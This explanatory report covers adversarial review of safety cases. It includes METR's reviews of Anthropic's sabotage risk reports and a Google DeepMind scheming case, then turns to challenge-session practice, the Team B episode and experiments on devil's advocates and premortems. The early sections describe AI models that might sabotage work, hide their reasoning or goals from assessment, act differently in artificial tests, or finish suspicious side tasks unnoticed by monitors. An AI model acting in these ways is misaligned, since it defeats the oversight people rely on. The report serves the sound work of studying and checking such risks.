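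The review was slower because the reviewers did not work closely with the developer. If they had, they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing risk analysis and system description. Instead, they spent time constructing their own, though this kept their judgement independent of the developer's. They recommend that developers state which decision a case supports and what evidence would overturn it, give trusted reviewers controlled access to confidential material, and answer challenges over several rounds. The published review was only a first response, and the reviewers report no revision of the case.

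### METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports

Reviewers of a rival developer's report had much better access. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of the company's models taking harmful actions on their own that contributed to a later catastrophe. The report was practice for obligations that the company's safety policy might impose later. Anthropic published it in October 2025 with two reviews, an internal one by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger of the company's Alignment Stress-Testing Team and an external one by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI models.

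For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, sample data, and evidence behind an earlier internal decision about the model's abilities. METR also sent a checklist of assumptions its assessment would depend on and interviewed key employees. It asked how the company had checked its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the work behind it. METR could not publish the answers to the checklist.

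Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on its planned redactions to the report. METR judged them small, accurately marked and justified by commercial secrecy or the danger of misuse. It recommended summarising some information about how much the models differed from their predecessors, and Anthropic added some of that to the published version. Readers therefore know that an outsider has seen the redacted text and doesn't think it hides a flaw in the argument.

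METR agreed that the risk was very low but disputed some of the reasoning. Anthropic had cited the model's vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round its restrictions, as a sign that it was unreliable at complex work. METR thought the two were largely unrelated, so the model would be about as easy to jailbreak whether or not it was reliable at such work. Anthropic also claimed that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR's more serious objection was that this claim does not cover simple reasoning.

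Anthropic changed its report in response to the exchange with METR, and METR confirmed that the published version addressed many of its earlier points. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final review listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. The difference is not the number of issues fixed in the report, because some issues in the final review were new and Anthropic had settled others in conversation.

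### The second report, on Claude Opus 4.6

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, under similar arrangements. METR saw five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version and a draft of the Stress-Testing Team's review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It again accepted the redactions, but thought that some information in one passage could be made public with little downside, and that the label on another, "public safety reasons", should also have mentioned operational security.

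METR again agreed with the conclusion but had two major disagreements with the support for it. The first concerned the company's tests for bad behaviour. Models may recognise that a test scenario is artificial, which would make good behaviour in it less informative, and METR knew of some low-severity misbehaviour that the tests had missed. The second concerned the evidence for a limit on what the model could do on its own. This came mainly from a small survey of Anthropic's staff, a method METR did not think would reliably catch worrying new abilities.

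METR rated one of the report's four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's assessment, "Uncertain", but still marked "Agree" for the overall conclusion. Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, an open doubt about a claim would leave everything resting on it unsupported. But METR was judging the conclusion as well as the argument, and it used evidence from outside the report. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

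That is a reasonable way to estimate risk, but it means that METR's agreement does not show that the written argument is sound. METR had asked Anthropic in 2025 to state which evidence was critical, so that readers could tell when the conclusion should change.

Anthropic's private answers settled several of METR's 2026 doubts. METR dropped an objection about the model's greater willingness to help with safety research after Anthropic explained the cause. It downgraded another after learning more about a scan of the model's training environments, including that people had checked the 4% of environments on which the scan failed. Anthropic also disclosed that one experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability to complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed. METR then became slightly less concerned about that ability, but thought undetected errors in the other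 experiments were slightly more likely.

An outsider with only the published report could not have discovered the failed scans or the faulty experiment. The public has to trust that the doubts they raised were settled, because much of the information that settled them is not in Anthropic's report. METR relied on the company's answers.

| | Google DeepMind case | Anthropic, October 2025 | Anthropic, March 2026 |
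|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' approach | Try to show that the system is not safe to deploy | Judge the evidence and reasoning, and say whether they agree | The same |
| Access | The published paper and brief contact | Unredacted report, internal documents, interviews | Unredacted report, draft internal review, written answers |
| Verdict | Important gaps for a deployment decision | Agreed that the risk was very low | Agreed, with two major disagreements |
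| Reported effect | None beyond a chance to comment | Anthropic revised the report; issues fell from 23 to 12 | METR dropped or downgraded some issues |

The reviewers with the adversarial brief reached the harshest verdict, but we can't tell whether their approach was the cause, because the reviews also differed in the model, the argument, the access and the people. The questions differed too. The Google DeepMind reviewers asked whether the case justified its conclusion, while METR asked both that and whether the conclusion was probably true.

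The internal reviewers on the Stress-Testing Team can see material that an outsider might not know to request, but they work for the company whose claim they are checking. Their draft saved METR effort, but it may also have steered METR's attention towards doubts the company already had. The Google DeepMind reviewers recommend forming an independent view before reading the developer's assessment of its own weak points.

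### Later reviews and what companies agreed to

METR reviewed two versions of the Opus 4.6 report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and published both reviews. At the time, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the March version, and promised a further review if any differences materially affected its opinions. Publishing both reviews lets readers see how METR's assessment changed, but for a time they could not read the March version itself.

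In May, METR (2026) used the same procedure to review a section of another Anthropic report, on the risk from models automating research and development. It published an original and an updated review, with an appendix on the differences. The *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also draws on evidence from the Opus 4.6 review, including the redacted passages and the company's answers. A reviewer who returns to the same company can build on its earlier answers, but any undetected error in them would carry over.

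Control over publication affects what an outside reviewer can usefully say. METR had previously let companies review and approve some evaluation reports before release. In a later pilot assessment, several companies, including Anthropic, agreed to take part without the right to approve the industry-level report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR called this a meaningful improvement and wants every developer to accept periodic outside assessment of the risks from its internal use of AI. It also warned that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

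## Who challenges, and how a session is run

Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on Google DeepMind's scheming safety case. Few companies will spend that much time on every safety case. Reviewers are more likely to get a few days of reading and an afternoon meeting, and how much the meeting achieves depends largely on what people do before and after it.

Defence staff, safety engineers and bank regulators have each published advice on parts of a review session. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) covers assembling a team and reading a plan critically. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) covers challenges to the argument, and comes from the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network. US bank regulators have described what challengers need for others to act on their findings. Together, this advice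 makes a workable procedure, though it rests more on experience than on trials.

### Before the meeting

Somebody has to decide which claims to discuss. A rough test of a claim's importance is to remove it and see how much of the case still holds. Without "the interlock in the finished pump works as designed", nothing supports the pump's top claim, so that claim belongs on the agenda. So does any claim whose evidence all comes from one source. Three or four claims will fill an afternoon. If nobody chooses, the meeting begins at page one and may never reach the interlock, and if the proposer chooses, the weakest claim may be left out. The UK Ministry of Defence has a sponsor set the question. The sponsor commissions the challenge, gives the team its authority and must be prepared to act on its findings. For the pump, this might be the company's medical director.

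The challengers then read the case separately and write down their doubts before speaking to each other. The ministry warns that people defer to those in authority and, when unsure, copy those around them. A challenger who has just heard the chief engineer call the bench tests solid is less likely to ask where the dose readings came from.

The ministry also suggests looking for words such as "typically" and "generally", which can hide an assumption. For each assumption, the reader asks what evidence supports it, when it might fail and what would happen if it did, then marks it supported, caveated or unsupported. For example, if the pump case includes a claim that nurses "typically" hang the bag level with the patient's shoulder, the reader asks who observed them doing so. A separate check covers the sources, including whether the authors quoted them fairly and whether they are all of one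 type.

Separate reading also gives a hint of how much everyone has missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next, and software engineers have borrowed the method for faults. If one challenger finds $n_1$ doubts, another finds $n_2$, and $m$ of them appear on both lists, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

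If one challenger lists 12 doubts, the other lists 10, and 6 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20. The two have found 16 between them, so about four remain. The estimate is usually too low, because some doubts are easier to spot than others and both challengers notice the easy ones. If they compare notes first, the overlap grows and the estimate falls further. If all 10 of the second challenger's doubts were also on the first's list, the estimate would be 12, which wrongly suggests that nothing is left to find.

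People who find it awkward to attack a colleague's argument can use a premortem, a technique devised by the psychologist Gary Klein. The leader asks the team to imagine that the project has already failed badly, and everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons why. They take turns reading out one reason at a time until the lists run out, and the project manager then looks for ways to strengthen the plan. The pump team might imagine that a year after launch a patient has died of an overdose. A nurse might write that someone swapped the bag and forgot to reset the pump, while an electrician might blame the battery. The pump's makers can take part, since they can explain an imaginary death without calling their own case wrong. Someone still has to work out which claim in the safety case, if any, each reason contradicts.

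Finally, the challengers send their written doubts to a recorder, who merges duplicates, removes the names and passes the list to the proposer a few days before the meeting. The proposer can settle simple doubts in writing, such as one about a missing software version. Without this stage, the proposer hears every objection for the first time at the meeting and has to improvise, and the doubts of quieter challengers may never come up.

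### In the room

The meeting needs a proposer, a challenger, a chair and a recorder, though several people may share the challenger's role. The proposer should be someone who wrote the argument and has the authority to concede a point. The chair keeps time and makes sure each question gets an answer, but does not rule on whether the pump is safe. Without a chair, the two sides may spend the whole session on a single topic, such as the flow sensor. A chair who manages the proposer has a stake in the answer.

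The challenger states a doubt and says what evidence would settle it. The proposer restates the doubt in different words, to show they have understood it, and then answers. The chair asks the challenger whether the answer resolves the doubt, and the recorder reads back the outcome before anyone moves on. The ministry's rule for group discussion is that everyone speaks once before anyone speaks twice, and senior people speak last. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group advises against asking colleagues "Am I right?", because it tends to draw answers from people who agree. It is better to ask "Why am I wrong?"

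A company could replace the meeting with written exchanges, but misunderstandings then take longer to clear up. A lack of close contact with the developer also slowed the Google DeepMind review. Leaving out the recorder saves an afternoon of one person's pay, but the proposer and challenger may remember different agreements a month later.

### Dispositions, owners and dates

Before the meeting ends, each challenge gets a disposition (a recorded decision about what happens to it), an owner and a date. The pump team's log might look like this.

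| Challenge | Disposition | Owner | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The technicians read the dose from the pump's own flow sensor | Sustained: repeat the runs and weigh the fluid | Head of testing | 14 March |
| The interlock fails on a low battery | Refuted: the relay opens when the voltage falls | Circuit designer, who adds the analysis to the case | 7 March |
| Some of the software warnings may be real faults | Accepted as a residual doubt, with written reasons | Software lead | Review at the next software release |
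| Nurses silence the alarm | Unresolved: the proposer relies on training, and the challenger doubts that it works | Medical director | 10 March |

Each owner is one named person, because a task assigned to "engineering" may never get done. A refuted challenge stays in the log with the reason it was refuted. The SCSC working group points out that a finished argument cannot show who reviewed it, when, or how the authors dealt with each comment. This matters most for rejected comments, which leave no trace in the text.

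Challenges that are unresolved or miss their due date go to the sponsor, who can order more evidence, narrow the claim, or accept the doubt and sign for it. If a company skips this step, it accepts the doubt by default, because the pump still ships on the launch date.

Every repair to the argument can attract a new challenge, so the rounds could continue indefinitely. The SCSC working group describes a stopping rule in which the team applies a fixed list of guidewords to every part of the argument and finishes when the list runs out. The group acknowledges that this shows the team has done enough only if the list is complete. It also says a case can succeed without proving its claim. If the session ends with "we cannot yet show that the pump is safe on battery power", the company has learned something it needed to know before the launch.

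### Choosing the challengers

The UK Ministry of Defence prefers to form a red team for each project rather than keep a standing team for many tasks. It recommends four to eight members, ideally six. Smaller teams lack variety, and in larger ones each person contributes less. Some members should be experts in the subject and others good analysts who know nothing about it. On the pump team, an electronics engineer and a ward nurse would be the experts, and a newcomer might ask what "set maximum" means for a child.

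An ad hoc team takes time to assemble and may have disbanded by 14 March, when somebody needs to check that the head of testing weighed the fluid. A standing team is still there and remembers how the last three cases went wrong, but it keeps working with the same engineers, who learn which questions it asks. The British government also uses standing teams. The UK Civil Service's *Skills* (2023) describes one, the Office of Net Assessment and Challenge, which gives the Defence Secretary independent advice.

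The ministry's own handbook has moved away from formal red teams, largely because they take a lot of time and staff. The 2021 edition mostly teaches individuals to apply quick critical techniques to their everyday work, but this leaves nobody with a duty to refute the plan.

Outsiders have no stake in the plan and may bring knowledge that the people who wrote it lack. The ministry warns that the original team may resent them, and that an unscrupulous customer may use them selectively for "hatchet jobs" on plans the customer already dislikes. Insiders know which test reports exist and whom to ask for them, but they may hesitate to criticise people who will decide their next promotion. The missile defence review that Barrett and colleagues cite supports using outsiders, but that evidence is a single recollection.

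Another choice is whether to assign an opponent or find someone who sincerely disagrees. The Catholic Church long assigned one. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, Pope Sixtus V introduced the devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood. This official, formally called the Promoter of the Faith, wrote objections for the candidate's advocate to answer. Because the job required objections, they were not a sign of personal dislike. Pope John Paul II's 1983 reform removed much of the office's adversarial role.

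An assigned opponent is available for every case, including those that everyone likes. But he or she may not try very hard, and the ministry warns that a half-hearted challenge can leave people more confident in a bad plan than they were before. It recommends choosing a colleague who had little part in writing the plan and rotating the role, which also keeps any one person from getting a reputation for obstruction. A sincere opponent needs no encouragement to look for faults, but may care about only one of them. Psychologists have compared the two kinds of opponent in experiments.

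### Team A and Team B

In the 1970s the US government tested its intelligence on the Soviet Union by appointing people to challenge it, and the result became the standard warning against choosing challengers for their views. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, believed that the National Intelligence Estimates understated the progress of Soviet strategic weapons. In August 1975 its chairman proposed a "competitive analysis", in which outsiders would examine the same secret data. William Colby, then head of the CIA, put the board off. His successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976, an election year in which President Ford faced a strong challenge from the right of his party (Los Angeles Times, 1993).

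The government analysts became Team A. Team B consisted of three panels, which covered Soviet low-altitude air defences, missile accuracy, and strategy and objectives. The Harvard historian Richard Pipes chaired the panel on objectives. The advisory board had started the exercise because it thought the estimates too mild, and its members helped choose the panels. The two sides wrote their drafts separately and then confronted each other in three formal meetings.

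The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) assesses the procedure without trying to decide which side was right about the Soviet Union. The committee approved of outside review in principle and thought the technical panels had worked well, with give and take on both sides. It concluded that the make-up of the panel on Soviet objectives had "predetermined" the outcome, because its members represented only one part of the range of opinion. That panel also spent much of its effort criticising old estimates, although the advisory board and the head of the CIA had agreed that it should write alternatives to parts of the current one. The CIA and its partner agencies made matters worse by sending fairly junior specialists to debate famous and articulate opponents. One-sided details then leaked to the press.

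Senator Gary Hart went further in a separate statement, calling the exercise "a camouflage for a political effort" to make the estimates bleaker. He also argued that the official process already allowed dissent, and that the Defense Department had more people on Team A than the CIA or the State Department.

Defenders of Team B can answer that an opposing team is supposed to argue one side, and that a balanced panel might have repeated the compromises that produced the official estimate. There was also good reason to suspect the official estimates, since the CIA had forecast too few Soviet intercontinental missiles throughout the mid-1960s. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), a sympathetic reprint by a US defence think tank, also defends Team B's criticisms of method, including its objections to rivalry between agencies and to the habit of looking at each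 Soviet weapons programme in isolation. The institute believes that some of these faults persist in American intelligence today.

These answers justify asking hard-line critics to look for faults in the official reasoning, but they are less persuasive as a defence of the critics' own estimate. Team B expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but it had 235. The panel on objectives found no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, and treated this absence as ominous. On Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure, a finding that is equally likely whether or not the threat exists provides no support for the threat.

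The official estimates of the period generally overstated the Soviet threat too. The board had chosen opponents who believed that the estimates were too low, and nobody had the job of arguing that they were too high. The senators recommended that outside critiques continue, with broadly representative panels and closer supervision. Choosing challengers from one side is less dangerous with a safety case, because its authors are usually biased towards calling the system safe, and a challenger who pushes the other way is useful. The pump company should still avoid recruiting only people who already want to cancel the pump, and it should not let the challengers write the verdict.

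### Timing and access

The SCSC working group wants challenges to begin while authors are still writing the case, so that the authors find problems before a later reviewer does or an accident exposes them. The pump's makers can change a flow sensor cheaply while it is still a drawing. But an early challenger has little evidence to examine and mostly criticises plans. They may also end up defending any remedy they suggest. A late challenger sees the whole case, but by then the company has bought the sensors and told hospitals when to expect the pump.

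Holding two sessions avoids most of this. Insiders can run the first during design, and people who have never seen the case can run the second before release. The company pays twice, and the second group will probably repeat some of the first group's questions.

Challengers need access to the evidence itself as well as the summary in the safety case, and the ministry makes the red team leader responsible for getting it. METR used its access to Anthropic's staff and internal documents to settle doubts that a reader of the published report could only have raised. But wide access requires the company to trust the challengers with its secrets, and the challengers may adopt the company's view of which documents matter. They are less likely to do so if they submit their first doubts before the company opens its files.

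### The power to delay a release

American banks use mathematical models to estimate things such as the chance that a borrower will default. In 2011 the Federal Reserve issued SR 11-7, guidance on the risk of relying on a faulty model. Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2017), another bank regulator's adoption of the same guidance, explains in detail the three conditions that effective challenge depends on.

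The first condition is incentives. Challengers should generally have had no part in building the model and no stake in its approval, and the FDIC suggested tying their pay and appraisals to how good, critical and unbiased their reviews were. The second is competence, which includes knowing both the mathematics and the business that uses the model. The third is influence, which comes from explicit authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior managers. Without it, even an excellent report by a highly skilled challenger may have no effect.

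The FDIC also warned banks about relying on a model's users to challenge it. These users tend to question the parts that affect their own results, and are less likely to question an error in their favour. Users of the pump might behave similarly. Nurses will complain about an alarm that sounds too often, but may not notice one that fails to sound.

Under the same guidance, staff who check models should have explicit authority to challenge developers and escalate their findings. If they find significant deficiencies, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until someone resolves them. The FDIC suggested judging influence by whether challenges had led the bank to change its models or how it used them. The pump company could check its logs for challenges that altered a claim, a test or a launch date, leaving out small corrections to the wording.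 If it finds none in two years, either the cases had no faults or the challengers had no power to change them.

On 17 April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced SR 11-7. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the FDIC's adoption of SR 11-7 among the documents they rescinded. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge but lists its conditions as expertise, independence, and the standing and influence to bring about change. The definition no longer names incentives, although elsewhere the regulators mention conflicts of interest between model builders and the people who check their work. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for failing to follow it, but they can still act against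 unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly.

Giving challengers the power to delay a release has drawbacks. A week's delay to a pump may keep a useful machine from patients as well as lose the company money. A challenger with a veto may also become too cautious, since people will blame them for an overdose but rarely for a late pump. One compromise is to let the challenger stop the release for a limited time, say two weeks, after which it goes ahead only if the sponsor signs a written reason for overruling the objection. This gives the challenger time to make the case and makes the sponsor responsible for the decision.

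The challenger's career also needs protection, because an engineer who delays a launch may apply for a job on the same project a few months later. A separate reporting line helps, as does a guaranteed post to return to after a temporary assignment. Appraising the challenger's work is harder, because counting objections encourages trivial ones and counting on-time launches discourages raising any. The company could instead wait a year and compare the challenger's log with the faults that hospitals have reported, though a year may be too short for rare faults to appear.

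## Experiments on devil's advocates and real dissenters

A company that appoints a challenger hopes that the challenger will notice a doubt everyone else missed, and that the people who have to answer will examine their own reasoning more carefully. Management researchers and psychologists have tested both ideas since at least the 1980s, though mostly on business problems. Groups whose members disagree tend to do better than groups that agree quickly, but the experiments give less support to appointing someone to disagree.

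### Devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry and consensus

In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan gave groups of business students a strategy problem and assigned each group one of three methods. In devil's advocacy, half the group proposed a plan and the other half criticised it, without having to offer an alternative, until they agreed on a revised version. In dialectical inquiry, the second half instead built a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and the group debated the two. The consensus groups talked until everyone could accept a plan.

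For the infusion pump, a devil's advocate would attack the claim that the interlock prevents overdoses. In a dialectical inquiry, the opposing half might propose a mechanical valve instead and argue that nobody should rely on a circuit to stop a motor. Dialectical inquiry is closer to a counter-case, because both sides have to commit to a position.

Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy both led to better recommendations than consensus. Dialectical inquiry brought out the best assumptions, followed by devil's advocacy and then consensus. The consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to work together again and more willing to accept their group's decisions.

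Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, offer an explanation for the better plans. They compared each group's work with the average of its members' individual work. Groups that used either conflict method did significantly better than that average, and consensus groups did not. If one person out of four has spotted a flaw, a group that is trying to agree can easily lose the point. But a group could beat the average and still do worse than its best member working alone.

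Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, repeated the comparison over time with fast-advancing middle managers, and both conflict methods again outperformed consensus. Which of the two is better remains unsettled. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. The devil's advocacy groups produced better assumptions than the dialectical inquiry groups, the reverse of the 1986 result, but took longer to finish their plans.

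The results may disagree partly because researchers compared the methods with different alternatives. In *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, for example, the alternative was a strategy based on the advice of staff experts, and some participants received no aid. The paper also notes that earlier results conflicted. In 1990, Charles Schwenk therefore pooled the experiments in a meta-analysis, a statistical average of many studies. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), who study conflict in teams, he found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not. Collins, in a set of teaching notes called *Improving deliberation*, still describes the research on devil's advocates as mixed.

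None of these comparisons included a helpful critic. Neither a consensus group nor a person who receives an expert's plan has a reviewer. The experiments therefore support criticism over no criticism, and a cooperative colleague who reads the pump case carefully could provide that criticism. To show that the duty to oppose adds something, researchers would have to give two reviewers the same document and the same amount of time, then ask one to help and the other to refute.

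### When the dissenter is playing a part

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that people respond to someone playing devil's advocate as they do to a sincere opponent. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) includes her account of two experiments that she and her colleagues published in 2001.

In the first experiment, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and believed they were discussing a personal injury claim by computer. In fact, each was corresponding with a program that sent prewritten messages. Each participant had to choose one of eight bands of compensation, from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000", and the researchers knew from a pretest that everyone would start low. Two of the three simulated colleagues always agreed with the participant. The third either agreed too, argued for a high award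 as a sincere opinion, or argued for a high award because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate made identical arguments.

Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the claim. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter generally wrote more ideas of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate wrote more thoughts supporting the position they already held. Nemeth concluded that people in the devil's advocate group seemed to be persuading themselves that they had been right.

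This is the best-known evidence that role-play can harden the original view, but the difference Nemeth reports is between the devil's advocate and the sincere dissenter. Nemeth's account does not report the same difference between the devil's advocate and groups with no dissent, which would be needed to show that a devil's advocate is worse than no opponent. The researchers also measured what people thought about rather than how accurate they were, since no correct figure exists for pain and suffering.

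The second experiment tested whether a more convincing devil's advocate would do better. Groups discussed a management problem by computer for eight rounds. An accomplice of the researchers typed dissenting messages from the same script in every version. The participants then suggested as many solutions as they could.

| Dissenter | What the group knew of the dissenter's real view | Did the group produce more solutions? |
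|---|---|---|
| Sincere, with no assigned role | Opposed to the majority | Yes, and more creative ones |
| Devil's advocate | Nothing | No |
| Devil's advocate | Agreed with the majority | No |
| Devil's advocate | Opposed to the majority | No |

In the first and last rows, the group heard the same arguments from a person they knew believed them. The only difference was that in one of the two rows the experimenter had asked her to act as devil's advocate. Nemeth suggests that people do not bother to engage with someone they cannot persuade, and a devil's advocate cannot change position while playing the role.

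If that is right, a pump company could lose some of the value of a genuine sceptic by giving her the title of challenger. It might do better to invite her to say what she thinks. Nemeth's own example of authentic dissent shows that the difference between assigned and authentic dissent can be small. When the Catholic Church was considering Mother Teresa for sainthood, it invited Christopher Hitchens, a journalist who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. He believed what he said, but he was also speaking at the Church's request. The Church heard him and judged his argument irrelevant. Nemeth suspects that his criticism led to better scrutiny, but nobody can check this.

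Because every dissenter in these experiments used the same scripted words, any difference must come from how the audience regarded the speaker. That is the strength of the experiments, but also their main limit, because a challenger's most useful contribution is often the objection itself. If the pump's makers must answer an objection about the flow sensor in writing, they have to deal with the sensor whether or not the challenger believes the objection. Nemeth's experiments do not show whether an assigned opponent would notice the sensor problem more often than a friendly reader.

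### Which information a group looks for

Leveson worried that people who write safety cases look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and two colleagues studied a similar bias in an experiment, *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), which measured how strongly groups prefer further information that favours the choice they have already made.

The participants were 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organisations, in 67 groups of three. In some groups, all three members had privately favoured the same option before they met. In others, two favoured one option and the third favoured another. The researchers had some groups of each kind use a devil's advocate, so they could compare real disagreement with artificial disagreement.

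Real disagreement prevented one-sided search better than devil's advocacy did. The researchers traced much of the effect to confidence, which suggests that a group with a genuine dissenter is less sure of itself and so has more reason to look at both sides. Of the psychological experiments, this one bears most directly on Leveson's objection, because it tested working adults and measured a form of confirmation bias itself. But comparing two ways of producing dissent does not show how much bias remains with either.

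Companies also can't simply copy the experiment. The researchers could create disagreement by choosing people according to their private opinions, but a company reviewing the safety case for a pump may find that everyone who knows the pump approves of it.

Dissent can also help a group use what its members already know. Suppose three people are choosing between two pumps. All three know the same two advantages of pump A, and each also knows a different advantage of pump B. Each person sees two reasons for A and one for B, but together they know two reasons for A and three for B. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because the members can find the better choice only by pooling what they know. Garold Stasser and William Titus, who devised this kind of experiment, found in 1985 that disagreement made no difference. Some later experiments found a benefit, but in those the dissenting member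 had all the information, and so was better informed as well as in the minority.

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) removed that advantage in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*. They gave 135 groups of three a hiring decision with four candidates. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong favourite hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that started in disagreement found the best candidate more often, even when no member had favoured that person, and more often still when one had. A challenger can therefore be useful even when wrong, as Nemeth also argues, because the argument draws out facts that nobody had thought worth mentioning. In a review of the pump case, a mistaken objection about the alarm might prompt a nurse to describe how high people hang the bags.

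An assigned devil's advocate can help here too. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, teams that used the technique made better decisions than teams in free discussion. The comparison was again with groups that had no critic, and related experiments suggest that the benefit shrinks when the useful information is harder to uncover. Still, the result is good evidence that role-played dissent has some value. It probably differs from Nemeth's results because her advocate could only repeat a script, while a member of a real team can press for the missing facts.

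### Imagining that the plan has failed

In an experiment published by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington in 1989, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not judge whether the reasons were any good. Advocates of the premortem, in which a team explains an imagined failure of its project, often say that it improves people's ability to foresee problems by 30%, but Collins points out in *The premortem* that the figure does not mean this.

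The difference matters for a safety case. If a pump team lists thirteen causes of an overdose instead of ten, the three extra ones might include the bag hung too high, or they might all be more versions of operator error.

Most later trials measured confidence. Collins describes a 2010 trial by Beth Veinott and colleagues in which 178 students assessed a lockdown plan for an H1N1 influenza outbreak. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons did. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

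Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, asked 53 students to assess a university's plan for responding to a security breach, which gave everyone five days to change their passwords. Some students imagined that the plan had completely failed, some that it had completely succeeded, and some did an unrelated task. The premortem group lost the most confidence in the plan, with a reported effect of 0.81 standard deviations, which is usually considered large. In a second experiment with 43 students, those who did the premortem in groups lost no more confidence than those who did it alone. The pump company could therefore have its staff write their premortems separately, as the UK Ministry of Defence recommends for other doubts, without an obvious loss.

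A fall in confidence is an improvement only if people were already too confident, and nobody knew whether the lockdown plan or the password plan would have worked. A 2016 trial by Gallop and colleagues avoided this problem by using a historical case with a known outcome. They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave them 45 minutes to assess a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. Some teams brainstormed and others did a premortem. Senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used.

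The premortem teams found significantly more risks that the panel rated both creative and plausible. They were also better at identifying the rare and serious problems that people had missed in the real project. This is the strongest evidence for the technique because the answers could be checked and the participants were engineers assessing a technical system. However, there were only about twenty teams, and the study compared premortems with brainstorming, which is a weaker alternative than a reviewer who spends a week with the documents.

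Performance also improved in a field trial. Fifty-two Army cadets, working in teams, planned and carried out six short exercises, using a premortem for three and the usual military procedure for the other three. They committed fewer fouls with the premortem and spent no more time on planning.

Premortems may also encourage excuses. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies of 2,345 people who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Especially when compared with people who imagined success, those who did a premortem were less confident, but more of them blamed their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck. They were no more likely to do anything to improve their results.

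In the pump company, the equivalent would be a designer who imagines a fatal overdose and writes that a nurse forgot to reset the pump. That may be the right answer, because the pump must be safe when busy nurses use it, but it becomes an excuse if the designer leaves the pump unchanged. The studies concerned personal goals, and it is unclear whether a team that must assign each reason to an owner would behave the same way.

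### Reviewers with different faults to find

A company could also divide the search among its reviewers. Software engineers have tested this for inspections, in which several people separately read a document for faults and then meet to combine their lists. Inspection is cooperative because the document's writers benefit from the result. The experiments therefore test whether a specific assignment helps a reader find more faults, separately from any effect of hostility.

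In 1995 Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Victor Basili published an experiment with 48 graduate students in teams of three. The students inspected requirements documents, which state what software must do, for a steam plant's water-level monitor and a car's cruise control. Some reviewers had only a general description of the types of fault, and some also had a checklist. The rest each had a scenario, a step-by-step procedure for finding one class of fault, such as inconsistent data types. Members of the same team had different scenarios.

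Teams with scenarios found a larger share of the faults than the other teams. Their members were better at finding the faults they were looking for and no worse at finding the rest. The checklist gave no advantage over the general description.

Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies and got the same pattern of results. They scored each team by the share it detected of the faults they had found themselves, 42 in the water-level document and 26 in the other. They had not planted these faults, which makes them more realistic than artificial errors, but a team got no credit for finding a real fault that the researchers had missed. Porter and Votta also acknowledge a weakness in the design. Teams that began with scenarios had to keep using them, because they could not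 forget the procedure, so Porter and Votta could not rule out that these teams were more able.

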